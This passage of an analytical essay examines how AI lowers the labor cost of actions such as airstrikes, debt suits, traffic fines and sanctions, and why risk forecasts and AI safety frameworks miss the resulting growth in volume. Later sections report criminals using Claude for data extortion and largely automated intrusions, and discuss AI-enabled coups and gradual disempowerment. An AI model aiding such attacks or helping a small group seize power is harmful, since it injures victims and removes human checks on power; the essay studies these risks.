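The larger problem is that the rules changed at about the same time as the technology. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened this requirement and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began relying more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths even without AI.

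Airwars had no comparison group, such as a country where Trump had loosened the rules but the military was not yet using Maven. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not analyze them separately. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths. It is still evidence against the claim that AI made the campaign safer, because a large improvement in accuracy should have reduced deaths per strike unless the looser rules canceled it out.

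Public statements linking AI to particular strikes are rare. According to Airwars, the first came in February 2024, when an official at US Central Command said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported in March that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. O'Connor gives a later figure of 156 civilians killed, including 120 children.

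The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analyzed. An analyst working from old information could have mistaken the school for a military building.

US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations. The reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But nine months later the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own inquiry, so AI's role is not established. Maven supported nearly all US strikes, so this target probably passed through it too, but that doesn't show whether AI selected the school, failed to flag a mistake in an older database or only passed along what someone had entered.

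Out-of-date records mislead people as well as software. In 1988, long before AI targeting, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. AI could still have made the mistake in Minab more likely by speeding up target preparation. If staff have to prepare 1,000 targets for a single day, they have less time to compare each one with a recent photograph.

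Software could also do that comparison. Checking every target in a bank against new satellite images is tedious work that analysts lack time for, and a wall built ten years earlier should be easy to spot. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features like this because they rarely ask for them.

### Can AI make strikes more precise?

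Proponents of AI in targeting argue that better information prevents mistakes. An analyst who can see drone video, phone data and satellite images on one screen is less likely to confuse a school with a barracks. Software can also estimate how many people a given bomb would kill and suggest a smaller bomb or a time when fewer people are nearby. RUSI agrees that AI could save lives in this way if an army required high certainty before each strike, but concludes that Israel used it mainly to strike more targets faster.

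One of Israel's tools for estimating civilian harm had serious faults. A soldier told the Post about a program that estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

Suppose 4,000 people live in a district and the tower detects 900 phones. The program would put occupancy at 22.5% and show green. But small children don't have phones, and Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, so many batteries were dead. If only one in three people present had a working phone, 2,700 people would still be there, or 68% of the population. The soldier said that without AI the army might have phoned people to see if they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

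Seeing more doesn't guarantee better judgment either. During the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who says all three were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is telling the truth, his friends died because people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

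More precise strikes can still kill more civilians in total if the number of strikes rises enough. If an army doubles its strikes, civilian deaths per strike must fall by half to keep the total the same. In Somalia, strikes rose 2.4-fold, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, but they rose.

Supporters of AI reply that faster strikes can shorten a war and so reduce the total. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made this argument about Israel to the Post. The argument may be right about some wars, but there is little evidence for it so far. The war in Gaza had lasted more than 14 months when the Post published its investigation, and the fighting with Iran had lasted nearly nine when O'Connor wrote. Nobody can know whether either would have lasted longer without AI.

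Public data could show whether strikes are becoming more precise, but the US military now releases less of it. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year by December 3, 2026. The command stopped publishing its casualty estimates in 2025.

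## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all six cases, the number of actions rose steeply at some point, and something besides the technology also changed. The table gives one measure of volume for each case. Bank reports and sanctions have separate rows because different things drove them.

| Case and action | Volume before and after | What else changed | Next bottleneck | Who bore the errors | What checked the growth |
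|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: a report on a customer | 163,000 in 2000; 2.19 million in 2025 | Heavy penalties, the Patriot Act | Analysts who review alerts | Customers, who never find out | Very little |
| US sanctions: a party on the list | 912 in 2000; 9,421 in 2021 | Wars and foreign policy | Bank staff who clear false matches | Banks, and people with similar names | A new president's priorities |
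| US debt collection: a lawsuit | Under 1.7 million in 1993; about 4 million in 2013 | Far more debt sold to debt buyers | Supply of debts worth buying | People who did not owe the debt | Very little |
| Traffic cameras: a fine | 26,000 citations of all kinds in San Francisco in 2024; 122,000 in 2025 | Police wrote more tickets too | State limits on cameras | Car owners | Voters, courts, and drivers who slowed down |
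| Robodebt: an income review | 20,000 a year; 20,000 a week in late 2016 | A lower standard of proof, a savings target | Staff to answer questions | Benefit recipients | A court case |
| Police tracking: a geofence warrant to Google | 982 in 2018; 11,554 in 2020 | Word of the method probably spread | Google's cooperation | People who had been near a crime | Google stopped holding the data |
| Gaza: a strike | 136 a day in 2021; 429 a day in late 2023 | War aims, rules on civilian deaths | Human review, reportedly cut short | Civilians | Very little |

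Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The Robodebt comparison is between a yearly total and a weekly rate that the department can't have kept up for long, and the geofence count starts soon after police discovered the method.

In every case, the organization's errors mostly harmed people outside it. The limits on growth varied much more from case to case, and rising costs were seldom one of them.

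### Backlogs, thresholds and new purposes

Traffic cameras come closest to clearing a backlog. Police use them to fine people for speeding, which they already wanted to punish, but there were always far more speeders than officers. The US strikes in Iran look similar, because the target list shrank as forces worked through it.

Robodebt is the clearest case of a lower threshold, since the department accepted weaker evidence and seems to have pursued smaller sums. Israel's strikes on the homes of junior militants are another, because officials themselves considered those targets less valuable. Police plate searches show a lower threshold when an officer looks up a car over something as minor as a noise complaint, and a new purpose when a school uses them to check where its pupils live.

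There is too little evidence to classify several of the cases. Banks, debt collectors, and police who use AI to review video may have lowered their thresholds, but the national figures that would show it are missing. The growth in sanctions may not be a response to cheaper screening at all.

### Would volume have risen anyway?

Without cameras, San Francisco would have issued about as many tickets as the year before. Plate searches also depend on the technology, since no number of officers could find out where a car was last month.

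Sanctions would have grown even without better software, because governments impose them in response to wars. Bank reports and debt suits would probably have grown too, though by less. Even without AI, Israel would have bombed Gaza much more heavily in 2023 than in 2021, but it would have run short of targets sooner and found far fewer junior militants.

In Robodebt, the department lowered its standard of proof before the online system started, so it would have sent more letters even without the software, though not 20,000 a week.

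### What a sound test needs

To measure a tool's effect, a researcher has to estimate how many actions the organization would have taken without it. One way is to study a staggered rollout. Suppose ten offices get new software in January and ten more in July. A new law or a recession would affect all twenty, so a gap that opens between the two groups in the spring is probably due to the software, provided the offices would otherwise have followed similar trends. Researchers can also use a comparison group that never gets the tool, or a period when an organization has the tool but has not yet changed its policy.

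Israel's 2021 war is an example of the last kind. The army already had AI, had not yet loosened its rules, and struck no more targets per day than in some earlier wars. But one 11-day war is a small sample, and the software later improved.

Comparing US banks by size gives a rough test of whether software drove the growth in reports. Large banks generally used automated monitoring, so if it did, their reports should have grown fastest. GAO found that from 2004 to 2005 reports rose 42% at the largest banks and fell 19% at the smallest. However, the smallest credit unions, those with under $10 million in assets, filed 79% more reports that year and 85% more the next, and they are unlikely to have bought elaborate software. Fear of penalties or better training explains their growth more easily. GAO did not use these figures to separate the causes, and examiners may also have been stricter with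 large banks.

The IIHS study of cities that turned off their red-light cameras, which Hu (2024) summarizes, had a proper comparison group but measured fatal crashes, not the number of fines.

The best test of volume comes from Chile, where courts switched from in-person to online filing in 2016, a change that involved no AI. Thirteen of the country's seventeen court jurisdictions switched in July and the four largest in December, while contract law and creditors' rights stayed the same. *Digital State Capacity and Contract Enforcement* (Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Silveira, 2026) studied more than five million civil cases and found that the average court received 22% more cases after the change.

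Most of the added filings are small claims, worth up to about $2,000, that the creditor immediately declares it will not pursue. Creditors typically file them to document that they can't collect the debt, so they put little pressure on anyone. The number of other cases hardly changed in the first year. Firms with lower profits became more likely to file, as one would expect when filing costs fall, but firms that already filed in bulk increased their filings so much that the gap between large and small filers widened.

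The test only works up to December 2016, because after that every Chilean court used the new system and there was no comparison group. Chen and colleagues report that monthly filings had risen 28% by October 2019, but other trends could have contributed to the increase. Filings per court began to decline about six months after the switch, which could mean that creditors were partly clearing a backlog. The study doesn't measure how much the cost of a filing fell, so its results can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

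Other studies of courts found effects in opposite directions. In *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation*, Li found substantially more lawsuits in Chinese cities after internet courts opened there, but there were only three such courts, and some of the suits may have moved from other cities. Yang studied 70 US bankruptcy courts that introduced electronic filing at different times, and found that bankruptcies fell even though filing had become cheaper. Yang attributes this to the new system also letting debtors read documents from other people's cases. Some may have decided against bankruptcy after seeing how those cases went. Debtors who file for bankruptcy are also deciding about their own affairs, whereas a debt collector gains from an action against somebody else.

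California required debt buyers to provide more documents, which might have raised the cost of suing. Debt Collection Lab compared their suits with those of original lenders and found that the rule had no significant effect on the number of suits. This suggests that the rule did not make filing much more expensive, perhaps because software that fills in a complaint can attach another document at almost no extra cost.

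One policing test does involve AI. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that uses machine learning to recognize gunfire. A company employee checks each sound before police send officers. Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) found that dispatchers then took 22% longer to send an officer to emergencies unrelated to gunfire. Officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

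An earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), shows why. ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, which took up about 75 hours of officers' time and doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests or in the number of victims. So ShotSpotter removed the wait for somebody to report a shot, and the next bottleneck was the officers who had to respond. Chicago also opened new police support centers around the same time, which makes the result somewhat less certain.

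Chicago turned the microphones off in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, urgent response times then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had used them. That is about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attribute to the rollout, so other changes probably helped. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that the chair of the city council's public safety committee wanted to challenge the method behind the finding.

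There seems to be no comparable public study of location tracking or military targeting, so the evidence is weakest for the largest claims about AI and volume.

### Scandals and quiet savings

Almost everything known about Robodebt comes from a public inquiry, and much of what is known about Israel's targeting comes from investigative journalists. If an agency automates its casework and handles the same number of cases for less money, there is little reason for anyone to investigate it.

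Drawing cases from scandals can make demand expansion look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 agencies automate, and 10 of them start acting much more often. If five of those 10 cause a scandal and just one of the other 90 does, five of the six scandals will involve an expansion, even though 90% of the agencies did not expand. The six cases can therefore show how demand expansion happens, but not how common it is.

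Some expansion also goes unnoticed. Bank customers never learn about the reports, and the public found out about trivial plate searches only because campaigners obtained the logs. Scandals overrepresent organizations that expanded and hurt people who could complain, and they underrepresent expansions that nobody could see. It is hard to say which bias is larger, though most organizations probably have much more ordinary reasons to automate than any in the table.

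Studies of whole systems avoid much of this problem. Chen and colleagues looked at every civil court in Chile, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. GAO's figures likewise cover all US banks, including the small ones where reports did not rise.

### When more monitoring only adds work

Organizations often act against people who can adapt in response. The 2026 model by Jin and colleagues shows how this adaptation can use up the new capacity. In the model, a regulator chooses how good its detection will be, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. A firm that is caught and fined can either stop or pay to redesign the harmful product so that the regulator has to detect it again.

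In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $1,000 a day from illegal robocalls. When the regulator recognizes the scheme, it shuts the scheme down and imposes the largest fine the law allows, $10,000. The firm can then create a new version for $20,000. Including the next fine, the new version costs $30,000, so it pays off only if it runs for more than 30 days.

| Days the regulator needs to recognize a version | What the firm does | Cases per year | Days of illegal calls per year |
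|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Redesigns every time | About 4 | 365 |
| 45 | Redesigns every time | About 8 | 365 |
| 25 | Stops after the first fine | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

If AI cuts the regulator's time per case from 90 days to 45, the regulator's caseload doubles and the public gets just as many illegal calls. If AI cuts it to 25 days, the calls stop after the first case. Investment in detection reduces harm only above a threshold, and below that it mostly adds work. An official who saw only the rising caseload might think the tool was a success.

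The firm can use AI too. If that lowers the cost of a redesign to $5,000, a new version pays off after 15 days. The regulator that needed 25 days would then face about 15 cases a year, and illegal calls would continue every day. A companion article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, applies the same reasoning to phishing and investment scams, where the law is clear but the methods keep changing.

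A shortage of human reviewers can also make better detection useless. Suppose reviewers can check 100 flagged firms a week. If software flags 100 firms and 50 are guilty, the reviewers will find all 50. A more sensitive program might flag 400 firms, 80 of them guilty. If the reviewers can't tell which flags are most likely to be right, their 100 checks will find only about 20 guilty firms. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. ShotSpotter, which uses sensors to detect gunfire, may have this problem. The policy journal Vital City reports that officers in Kansas City were over 15% more likely to judge a report of gunfire unfounded in the area with the sensors.

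The model fits sanctions best of the six cases. CNAS reports that the Trump administration sanctioned 612 people and organizations under its Iran programs in 2025, and that 470 of them were not Iranian. Many belonged to foreign networks that help Iran evade earlier sanctions. If Iran can cheaply replace each trading company on the list, the Treasury can add names for years without stopping the trade. The counts alone don't show whether this is happening. The model does not fit Robodebt, because people can't change wages they have already earned.

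### Conditions for growth

An organization that looks only at its own costs and benefits will act when

b > c + q × h × x

where b is what it gains from an action, c is the cost of carrying it out, q is the chance that the action is a mistake, h is the harm a mistake does, and x is the share of that harm the organization has to pay for.

Suppose an action brings in $50 and has a 20% chance of being a mistake that does $1,000 of harm. If the action costs $80 to carry out, the organization won't take it. If software cuts that cost to $5 and the victims bear all the harm, the organization will. But if it has to pay for a quarter of the harm, its expected cost is $55 ($5 plus 20% of $250), and it won't. Once the cost of carrying out an action is close to zero, the organization weighs the gain almost entirely against what it expects to pay for errors.

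Volume should therefore grow most when five conditions hold: (1) there is plenty of latent demand, or many cases sit just below the old cost threshold; (2) the organization gains from each action; (3) other people bear the consequences of its errors; (4) those people have no good way to appeal, since successful appeals raise x; and (5) nothing else, such as a legal cap, limits the number of actions. Traffic cameras and US sanctions are useful tests of these conditions because both include a decline. Many cities dropped red-light cameras, and the Treasury added 44% fewer parties to its sanctions list in 2025 than in 2024.

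Latent demand was high in both cases, with many drivers to fine and many possible sanctions targets, so high demand alone can't have been enough for growth. Cameras also leave fewer violations to fine, because drivers who get fined slow down.

The gain to the organization explains much more. In 2025 the Treasury sanctioned far fewer Russians than before, but more Iran-related targets than in any year from 2017 to 2024. The department used the same technology in both campaigns, so the difference came from what the government wanted. The pace of new listings seems to have stayed moderate. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, counts 129 additions in June 2026, or about 1,550 a year if that month was typical.

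Traffic cameras show a similar difference. Speed-camera programs spread while red-light programs declined, although both kinds of camera require about the same staff effort per fine. Their gains diverged as some red-light programs stopped covering their costs and speed cameras became eligible for more federal money.

Others bore the consequences of the organizations' errors throughout all six cases, so this can't explain either decline. It may still matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these cases what would happen if an organization bore the consequences of its own mistakes.

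Appeals had a mixed record. Camera fines are fairly easy to contest, but a vote ended programs in Arizona, and few of the drivers who voted would have gone to a hearing over one ticket. New sanctions fell even though appeals were weak. The Treasury opened an online portal for removal requests only in June 2026, well after additions had dropped (Willkie (2026)). Debt suits best support this condition. Electronic filing let collectors sue in bulk, while in eight states people without lawyers could not file documents electronically in debt cases, according to Law360's *Courts' COVID-Fueled Tech May Hinder Those Without Attys*. When courts reopened after brief pandemic closures, national collectors used online tools to start thousands of suits a month (Route Fifty (2022)).

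The evidence on limits other than labor is strongest for cameras. New York City's speed-camera tickets jumped when the state lifted its limit on the cameras' operating hours, even though the technology hadn't changed. No similar limit explains the fall in sanctions.

Sanctions also suggest a condition beyond the five. The technology has to reduce the work for whoever decides how often to act. Screening software made it easier for banks to check names, but the Treasury still had to prepare the case for each new listing. If the Treasury began using AI to prepare those cases, each listing would take less work, and a later rise in additions during a period of steady foreign policy would be much better evidence that automation caused the increase.

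## Whether AI risk forecasts should count the added actions

People forecasting the harm from an automated system can assume either that the organization using it will act as often as before, so only its error rate changes, or that the organization will act more often because each action takes less labor. This choice can determine whether a forecast shows harm falling or rising. Most safety testing today relies on the first assumption.

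### Fewer errors per action, more errors in total

The harm from mistakes is

H = N × q × h

where N is the number of actions, q is the share that are mistakes, and h is the average damage a mistake does.

Suppose an agency acts 10,000 times a year and is wrong 5% of the time. It then buys an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | Actions | Error rate | Errors | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
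| Before AI | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 9,500 |
| With AI, same volume | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| With AI, 20 times the volume | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| Break-even at that volume | 200,000 | 0.25% | 500 | 199,500 |

If AI cuts an agency's error rate by 80%, a forecaster who assumes the number of actions stays the same will predict 80% fewer errors. But if the agency acts 20 times as often, it will make four times as many errors as before. To keep the total from rising, the error rate has to fall by at least the same factor as the number of actions rises.

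The 1% figure may also be too low for the new cases. A developer usually tests a system on past cases, which the agency chose when each one was expensive. If the 190,000 added cases are weaker and the system gets 3% of them wrong, the total is 5,800 errors. The developer's test result would still be accurate for cases like those it tested.

The damage per error can change too. California lowered its red-light camera fines, so each wrong ticket there now costs the driver less. Some actions also do harm without any mistake. If police correctly identify everyone at a peaceful protest, q is zero, but people may still be afraid to attend the next one. For uses like that, a forecaster has to look at N itself.

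### What forecasters count now

Many tests of dangerous AI abilities measure how much a model helps one user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a trial in which novices answered questions on biosecurity, some with several leading AI models and some with only an internet search. The difference in performance between the groups is the "uplift" from AI. Companies and governments increasingly rely on such trials when deciding whether to release a model. The trials don't show how many people would attempt an attack, or how often.

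The leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they define what a model must be able to do before they add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the industry's main safety body has a framework that covers cyberattacks, but thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to set.

OpenAI comes closest to counting added actions. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three cyber tiers if it substantially helps small organizations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One example is a model that can increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons instead measures help per user, and a model reaches it if it gives a novice meaningful assistance in making a known threat.

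Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on capability levels. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google also considers how widely it will deploy the model and how often related incidents have happened. If a model doesn't reach any level, Google treats the risk as acceptable. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, although the company still tests for cyber abilities.

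These frameworks would miss most of the expansions in the six cases. Robodebt, for example, used simple arithmetic, so no capability test would have flagged it. The companies wrote the frameworks to address catastrophic misuse, so missing these expansions isn't a failure by that standard.

A single-incident test can also miss harm that is spread over many small actions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Robodebt's unlawful claims came to about A$1.76 billion, or roughly US$1.2 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The scheme would exceed the threshold if it were counted as one incident, but not if it were counted as 526,000 separate incidents of about A$3,300 each, one for each person affected.

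The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that fully automated cyberattacks would remove the human bottleneck and could let criminals attack on a much greater scale. It also says that AI's effect on the number of attacks so far is unknown, because a rise in recorded attacks might only mean that defenders are detecting more of them.

### Two models that let volume grow

A few researchers have built forecasts that include the attacks AI would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Growth in the first two is called "volume uplift". If AI raised the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the attempts per attacker from 10 to 20, total attempts would triple from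 1,000 to 3,000 a year.

Nine security experts estimated these quantities for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and a language model played the experts for eight other kinds of attack. None of the four quantities explained most of the added risk across all nine kinds of attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and the simulated experts gave reasons such as a higher risk of getting caught. In the ransomware estimates, more attackers went after small businesses, while the number targeting large ones hardly grew. This would fit if large companies were already worth attacking and small ones were not quite worth the cost.

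The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and those quantities matter most for demand expansion. The language model's estimates of them were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions, and the results are also becoming outdated. The best model they considered solved 55% of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks, and by mid-2026 the top score on that benchmark was about 93%.

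Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They estimate that if a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were open to the public, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its full level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year without that cut, compared with a baseline of about $500 billion from all cybercrime. They chose many of the inputs by judgment, so the $67 billion is more an illustration of the method than a forecast. It still shows how far a yearly total can exceed a limit that lawmakers wrote for single incidents.

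### Why most people never get hacked

Crime is a good test of whether labor costs limit harmful actions, because the harm falls on others and no law sets how many crimes criminals commit. If cheap labor leads to more actions anywhere, it should lead to more crime.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that most internet users escape harm, even though many are careless, because an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name might get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that would work on somebody are therefore never worth mounting.

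Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Some attacks, such as spam, cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand. Others require work on each victim, so criminals have to choose victims worth more than average, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Most people aren't rich enough to be worth the trouble. It is also hard to tell who will fall for the scheme, so criminals waste a lot of effort on people who won't.

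If one person in 10,000 would lose $2,000 to a certain fraud, and each attempt costs $100 in labor, the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. To reach that rate, he has to find signs that are about 500 times as common among people who would fall for the fraud as among everybody else. Herley points out how hard that is. Even after decades of medical research, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has breast cancer as one who doesn't.

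If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the criminal breaks even with one success in 2,000, and the signs need to be only five times as common among people who would fall for the fraud as among those who wouldn't. A method as accurate as a mammogram would now be good enough. Among a million people, it would pick out 94 of the 100 who would fall for the fraud, along with about 65,000 who wouldn't. The criminal would lose more than $6 million by approaching all of them at the old cost, but would earn about $123,000 at the new one. The number of attempts would go from zero to about 65,000, which no estimate based on past attempts would have predicted.

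Several papers predict this kind of change. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will make viable targets of many organizations that were not worth a criminal's time before, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) judged that the tailored attacks it studied were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that language models, unlike human labor, get cheaper over time.

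### What crime figures show so far

There are few good figures on how many victims one criminal can now reach. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In a separate case that November, a group of hackers had AI do 80% to 90% of the work of breaking into computer systems, with people making only the main decisions. If skilled labor had been the group's only limit, it could have attacked five to ten times as many targets with the same staff.

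Neither case proves that crime has grown. Nobody knows how many organizations the same people would have attacked without AI, and companies are likely to publicize their most striking cases. The International AI Safety Report cites a 32% rise in attacks on people's logins in the first half of 2025. It says AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but attributes the growth in ransomware mainly to other causes.

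These figures are also old by the standards of AI. No model released before 2026 could complete one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, in results that Anterola and colleagues cite, and developers have since released stronger models. A simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one, but the labor needed for an attack is clearly falling fast.

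For criminals who steal bank passwords, the next bottleneck is getting the money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limited these thefts. AI that steals passwords faster would therefore do little to increase this kind of theft.

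The limit on cashing out seems to have loosened since Herley wrote. Ransomware victims can pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those payments. Herley cited estimates that all the world's spammers combined earned tens of millions of dollars a year, while people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures measure different things, but the gap makes it hard to believe that cashing out is as difficult as it was. A forecaster who relied on the old bottleneck would therefore have been wrong even before AI became useful to criminals.

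### Orders that need many willing people

Some writers think that the need for staff restrains governments as well as criminals, and that losing this restraint could be the most dangerous effect of AI. A ruler who wants to arrest the opposition needs police officers, clerks, drivers and guards. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the newspapers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials has always been a check on people who try to seize power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need that cooperation. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which nobody plots to seize power. Governments pay attention to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.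 As AI takes over those roles, governments would have less reason to care what people want.

An illegal operation is harder to keep secret when it involves more people. If each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a team of 20 keeps the secret 82% of the time, while a team of 2,000 has about two chances in a billion of doing so. These are the sizes of the two US targeting cells, the smaller with Maven and the larger without it, although nothing suggests that either did anything illegal. The calculation assumes that people act independently, but real people watch what their colleagues do, and a group that has begun to obey may go on obeying.

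Staff refusal has a mixed record. Palantir took over Project Maven after Google's employees protested, and Robodebt ran for years despite an early warning from government lawyers. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees by 1989, in a country of about 16 million, so a determined government can find many willing staff. But East Germany had to pay them all, and in the end many of the state's own forces would not fight to save it.

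People other than a government's staff can also restrain it. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. This is a fair reply to Kulveit and colleagues, as long as elections continue to decide who governs. It is a weaker reply to Davidson and colleagues, because an election result means little if the people with weapons ignore it. A machine could also be built to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Whether it would refuse them depends on who built it and who could change it.

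The evidence on existing AI systems is more about surveillance and policing than coups. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in six countries, including Flock's plate readers in the United States and Israel's Lavender. They describe AI as greatly reducing the cost and labor of mass surveillance. They also found that human oversight often failed, in democracies as well as autocracies, because users didn't follow the rules. They did not measure how much the number of people under surveillance had grown. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that much greater capacity to enforce the law will both strengthen and undermine legal institutions.

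This argument concerns a rare but enormously damaging event. An elasticity is little help in forecasting it, because no series of past coups shows how many more there would be if each needed fewer people. Forecasters would do better to track how many people a government would need for a given operation, and whether any of them could still stop it.

### When added actions matter less

Labor is often only one of several limits. The International AI Safety Report notes that getting propaganda in front of people often costs more than producing it. If labor makes up 20% of the cost of a campaign, making labor free lowers the total cost by only 20%, and even an elasticity of 2 would then increase the number of campaigns by 56%.

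AI also makes labor cheaper for defenders, who can use it to find and fix a flaw in a program before criminals exploit it. One fix can protect every user who installs it. But defenders may have to improve a great deal to keep up. In the fraud example, the cost per attempt fell from $100 to $1, so the success rate above which fraud is profitable fell from 5% to 0.05%. To restore the old deterrent, defenders would have to make success a hundred times less likely. It might be easier to reduce the profit from each successful fraud, for instance by making more payments reversible.

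Forecasts that count the added errors should also count the added benefits. In the agency example, AI and higher volume bring 1,500 more errors a year and 188,500 more correct actions. The change does more good than harm unless one error does at least about 126 times as much harm as one correct action does good. The benefits would easily outweigh the harm for legal aid and most speed cameras, but might not for airstrikes on family homes. This comparison assumes that the added actions are as valuable as the old ones, which is doubtful when an organization has lowered its threshold for acting.

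The hardest objection to answer is that elasticities are seldom known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recognizes that AI can raise both the frequency of attacks and their success rate, but finds little research that actually estimates the risk. None of the six cases in the previous section's table has a reliable measure of both the fall in cost and the resulting rise in volume. A forecaster who picks one elasticity and multiplies by it will therefore get a precise estimate without evidence to support it.

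Holding volume fixed has the same problem, because it means assuming that the elasticity is zero. That is reasonable for an organization with a fixed caseload, such as an office that has to process every tax return once, but zero is probably the least likely value for debt collection, police searches or fraud.

### Working with a range

A forecaster can test whether the conclusion changes under different elasticities. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 actions and a 5% error rate, AI might cut the full cost of an action by 90% and lower the error rate to 1%.

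| Elasticity | Actions | Errors | Compared with 500 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | Down 80% |
| 0.4 | 25,100 | 251 | Down 50% |
| 0.7 | 50,100 | 501 | About the same |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Twice as many |
| 1.3 | 199,500 | 1,995 | Four times as many |

The break-even elasticity is

e* = log(factor by which the error rate falls) / log(factor by which the cost falls)

Here the break-even elasticity is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. The forecaster only needs to know whether the actual elasticity is likely to be above or below that. Total errors would fall if demand for the agency's actions responded as weakly as demand for energy usually does, but would double if the agency had a long queue of cases and staff time was its only limit.

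Forecasters can sometimes cap the number of actions using the next bottleneck, without estimating an elasticity. If every action needs a court hearing and the courts can hold only 40,000 a year, an error rate of 1% means at most 400 errors a year, which is fewer than before. The forecaster then has to ask whether that limit will hold, since the Israeli army reportedly cut its human checks when they became too slow.

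Better data would narrow the range. For cyberattacks, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. Researchers would also need to count attempted attacks, including the failed ones that victims rarely report.

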